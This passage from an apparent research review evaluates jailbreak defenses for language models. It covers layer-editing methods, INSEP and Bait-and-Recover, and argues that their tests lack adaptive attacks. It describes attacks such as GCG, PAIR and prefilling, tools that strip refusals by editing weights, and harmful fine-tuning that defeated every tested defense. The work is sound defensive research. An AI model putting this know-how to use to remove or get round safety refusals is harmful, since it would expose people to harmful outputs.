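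|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINM | SafeEdit's 48 attack prompts | No | None, since the prompts are fixed | No |
| LED | GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer, DeepInception | Not stated, probably not | Default settings of the EasyJailbreak toolkit; GPT-4 as the attacking model | No |
| Layer-AdvPatcher | GCG, PAIR, DeepInception | Not stated in the main text, probably not | EasyJailbreak defaults; GPT-4o mini as the attacking model | Not in the main tests |
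| DELMAN | GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR | Unclear, probably not | Each attack's original settings | No |

The attacker's access to the edited model depends on the answer in the third column. GCG needs the weights of the model it attacks, while PAIR needs only the model's replies. If the researchers ran both attacks on the original model, the attacker had full access only to that model and could try each prompt just once on the edited one.

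Zhao and colleagues don't say which version of the model they attacked when they tested LED, but they may have used the same prompts with and without the defense. They seem to have done this for another defense, a perplexity filter. PAIR succeeded 85.0% of the time on Mistral-7B and 2.1% on Llama-2-7B both with and without the filter, and the rates for AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer on Llama-2-7B didn't change either. These attacks involve chance, so new runs would probably have given slightly different figures. This evidence isn't conclusive for LED, because Zhao and colleagues could have used a different procedure for defenses that change the weights.

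The paper's introduction warns that adaptive attacks may overcome earlier defenses, but the paper reports no adaptive attack on its own defense.

The percentages in *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch* are a similar clue. On Mistral-7B, PAIR's success rates fit a set of 48 prompts for every defense. On Llama-2-7B, they fit a set of 44 for every defense, apart from one apparent copying error. We would expect this if the researchers made one list of prompts for each original model and reused it for every defense.

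For DELMAN, Wang and colleagues write that they generated prompts "for each model under test", which could mean the two original models or every defended version of them. The computing time favors the first reading. At Mazeika and colleagues' estimated speed, running GCG on all 500 harmful requests would take about 333 GPU hours for the two original models, but almost 1,700 for all ten versions in the main comparison. The whole project took 680 GPU hours. Shorter GCG runs could weaken this argument, but *EVA*, from the same group, also supports the first reading because it presents attacks regenerated against edited models as a separate test.

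So the published scores mostly measure whether an edit stops jailbreak prompts that worked before the edit. That has some value, because many people copy prompts they find online. But the scores don't measure resistance to someone attacking the edited model itself.

### Adaptive tests of related defenses

JBShield is a defense that looks for signs of jailbreaks in hidden states. It was reported to hold ASR to 0% in some settings, even against attacks modified to get around it. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) used a stronger adaptive attack and found an average ASR of 46.2% on Llama-3-8B. JBShield is a detector and doesn't edit weights, so this figure can't be applied to LED or DELMAN, but it shows that a defense can withstand one adaptive attack and still fail against a stronger one.

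Defenses vary in how well they do in adaptive tests. R2D2 held up well against GCG prompts made for the defended model, whereas circuit breakers lost their claimed robustness to one type of attack within weeks. A defender can't assume either outcome for a layer edit without running an adaptive test.

### When the attacker holds the weights

The attacker considered so far can change only the prompt. Anyone who downloads a model can also edit its weights to remove its refusals. If the developer has already published the unedited model, as with Llama-2 and Mistral, an attacker can use that version without changing any weights. A defensive edit can protect released weights only if the developer makes it before the first release and it survives tampering.

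The threat is widespread. *Bait-and-Recover* (2026) reports that users of one public tool for removing refusals had made over 3,000 models with it by May 2026, according to the tool's documentation.

*Bait-and-Recover* proposes a defense against tools that remove a model's refusals by measuring an internal signal linked to refusal. The defense plants a misleading signal in one layer and trains the next layer to repair the damage, so the model behaves normally but the measurements are wrong. It protects existing refusals from removal but isn't meant to make the model refuse more jailbreak prompts.

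The researchers tested the defense on four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. For each model, an automated search tried 200 edits, and the researchers recorded the lowest refusal rate among edits that barely changed the model's behavior on ordinary prompts. These minimums averaged 16.25% without the defense and 71.75% with it, so the defended models still failed to refuse about 28% of harmful requests after the most damaging edits. The searches used the tool's default way of measuring refusal, which the defense was designed to distort.

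*Bait-and-Recover* also targets specific layers, covering 15 to 21 neighboring layers in the middle and later parts of each network. For three of the four models, the researchers used every layer in a preset range. For the fourth and largest, they chose among layers by measuring where harmful and harmless requests were easiest to tell apart. As with DELMAN, most of the layers came from a general rule rather than a search.

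### INSEP's comparison of seven defenses

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, also try to protect refusal from weight edits, but they weaken the signal instead of planting a false one. Let $p$ be how far a request's hidden state points along the refusal feature, the direction that ReFAT also uses. For a set $U$ of harmful requests and a set $S$ of harmless ones, INSEP trains the model to reduce

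$$d = \frac{\big(\operatorname{mean}_U p - \operatorname{mean}_S p\big)^2}{\operatorname{Var}_U p + \operatorname{Var}_S p}$$

which is large when the two groups lie far apart compared with the spread within each. Other terms in the loss preserve the original model's refusals and its answers to harmless requests. The model therefore has to keep refusing without relying on the signal that attackers measure.

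On Llama-3.2-1B, this reduced a score for telling harmful requests from harmless ones along the refusal feature from 0.997 to 0.488, where 0.5 is chance. A different linear classifier could still separate them almost perfectly, so the model hadn't lost the distinction.

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defenses on eight models from 2024 and 2025, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Three of the six were circuit breakers, LAT and ReFAT. The others were ART and AMRA, which also target refusal-removing edits, and Booster, which targets harmful fine-tuning. The researchers used four weight-editing attacks and prefilling, and they trained each defense three times on each model. They combined the results into one score:

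$$(1-\text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1-\text{over-refusal}) \times \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{original}}}\right)$$

Harm is a classifier's score from 0 to 1. Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the question.

| Defense | Combined score (higher is better) | Average harm | Harm under the most effective attack |
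|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.083 | 0.113 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.563 | 0.308 | 0.571 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.352 | 0.386 |
| LAT | 0.517 | 0.225 | 0.506 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.377 | 0.645 |
| No added defense | 0.469 | 0.499 | 0.820 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.586 | 0.704 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.378 | 0.162 | 0.215 |

Broken answers lower the combined score, even though they improve the harm score. On Qwen2.5-7B, AMRA had slightly lower average harm than INSEP (0.063 compared with 0.075). But only 53% of AMRA's answers were direct and it lost some knowledge, so its combined score was less than half of INSEP's. Testing with a single attack can mislead, as the last column shows. LAT's average harm was 0.003 under prefilling but 0.506 under one of the weight edits.

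INSEP's lead is probably smaller than the table suggests. Its developers ran the rival defenses at their published default settings, which didn't always suit the new models. On Qwen2.5-7B, circuit breakers had almost the same harm scores as the undefended model under four of the five attacks. The best of 100 circuit-breaker versions scored 0.763, up from 0.459, compared with 0.864 for INSEP at its defaults. INSEP also trains directly against prefilling. With that attack left out, it lost first place on Mistral-7B but kept it on the other seven models.

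INSEP hasn't passed a full adaptive test either. Brugere and colleagues did rerun the attacks on every defended model, which the layer-editing papers don't seem to have done. However, the attack prompts largely overlapped with INSEP's training data, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test an attacker who optimizes a new attack against the defended model. When they let the attacker search more widely on Llama-3.2-1B, the worst-case harm was 0.328, compared with 0.146 in the standard tests. An extended version of INSEP reduced the worst-case harm to 0.133.

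Harmful fine-tuning defeated all seven defenses. After 100 steps on Llama-3.2-1B, harm ranged from 0.705 to 0.790, compared with 0.727 for the undefended model. Brugere and colleagues left this attack out of their main comparison because it didn't distinguish between defenses, but it may be the paper's most important result for a developer deciding whether to publish weights. Although the test covered only one small model, it gives no reason to expect any of these methods to stop an attacker who can do a short training run.

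The comparison didn't include DINM, LED, Layer-AdvPatcher or DELMAN, and their results against jailbreak prompts are a poor guide to how they would have done. ReFAT, for example, resisted prompts well in Yu and colleagues' tests but did worse than no defense in this comparison. A bad reproduction may explain part of this, because ReFAT made even prefilling far more effective on Qwen2.5-7B. Still, none of the four editing methods prepares a model for changes to its weights, so I expect them to offer little protection.

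### Can a defender keep re-editing?

Defenders of weight editing can reply that an edit doesn't have to last. Wang and colleagues present DELMAN as a dynamic defense, which a developer can update without much retraining as new jailbreaks appear. The edit takes 0.4 hours on Vicuna-7B according to *EVA*, which is about as long as GCG needs for a single prompt.

The evidence on successive edits supports this reply only weakly. DELMAN's protection mostly survived four successive edits on Llama-2-7B, but each edit added a new category of harmful request. None was made to counter a new attack on a request the model had already learned to refuse, which is the situation the reply is about.

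DELMAN may not work well against attackers who adapt to its edits. If a new jailbreak prompt gets an answer about bombs after the defender has already edited "bomb", a second edit would start from much the same key, because DELMAN computes its keys from harmless sentences and not from the attack. The second edit could change the value tied to that key, but this might not help if the attack works by weakening the refusal in later layers, so it would need to be tested.

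DINM is better suited to responding to adapted attacks because it trains on the attack prompt itself, but repeated DINM edits damaged most of the models that Dong and colleagues tested.

Testing an edit takes longer than making it. A defender who regenerates 500 GCG prompts after every edit needs about 167 GPU hours to check a change that took less than half an hour. A defender who skips the check may ship an edit that undoes an earlier one or damages ordinary answers. Re-editing also works only for models the developer hosts, because the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

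### What an adequate adaptive test would contain

A good test would begin by running every attack from scratch on the edited model, with the same budget as on the original. It would also need the following:

- At least one attack designed by people who know exactly what the edit changed and want to defeat it, preferably from outside the group that developed the defense.
- A stated budget and level of access, with results at several budgets. A request should count as broken if any attempt succeeds.
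- A judge that separates refusals, harmful answers and broken text, along with over-refusal scores for the same edited model.
- The same attacks on an adversarially trained model and on a model with edits to randomly chosen layers, to show whether choosing the layers helps.
- Repeated training runs, because one lucky edit could look robust.

To test re-editing, researchers would attack the edited model, edit it again using the successful prompts, and attack the new version, repeating this over several rounds. In each round, they would also rerun old attacks and harmless requests. Developers who plan to release weights would need separate tests of attacks that use weight edits and fine-tuning.

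The groups that developed these methods could run a first round of the prompt-based part with the standard attacks. It could cover seven versions of one 7-billion-parameter model: the original, the four layer edits, an edit to random layers and an adversarially trained version. Running GCG on 200 requests for each would take about 470 GPU hours, less than the DELMAN project used in total. Repeated runs and purpose-built attacks would add to that.
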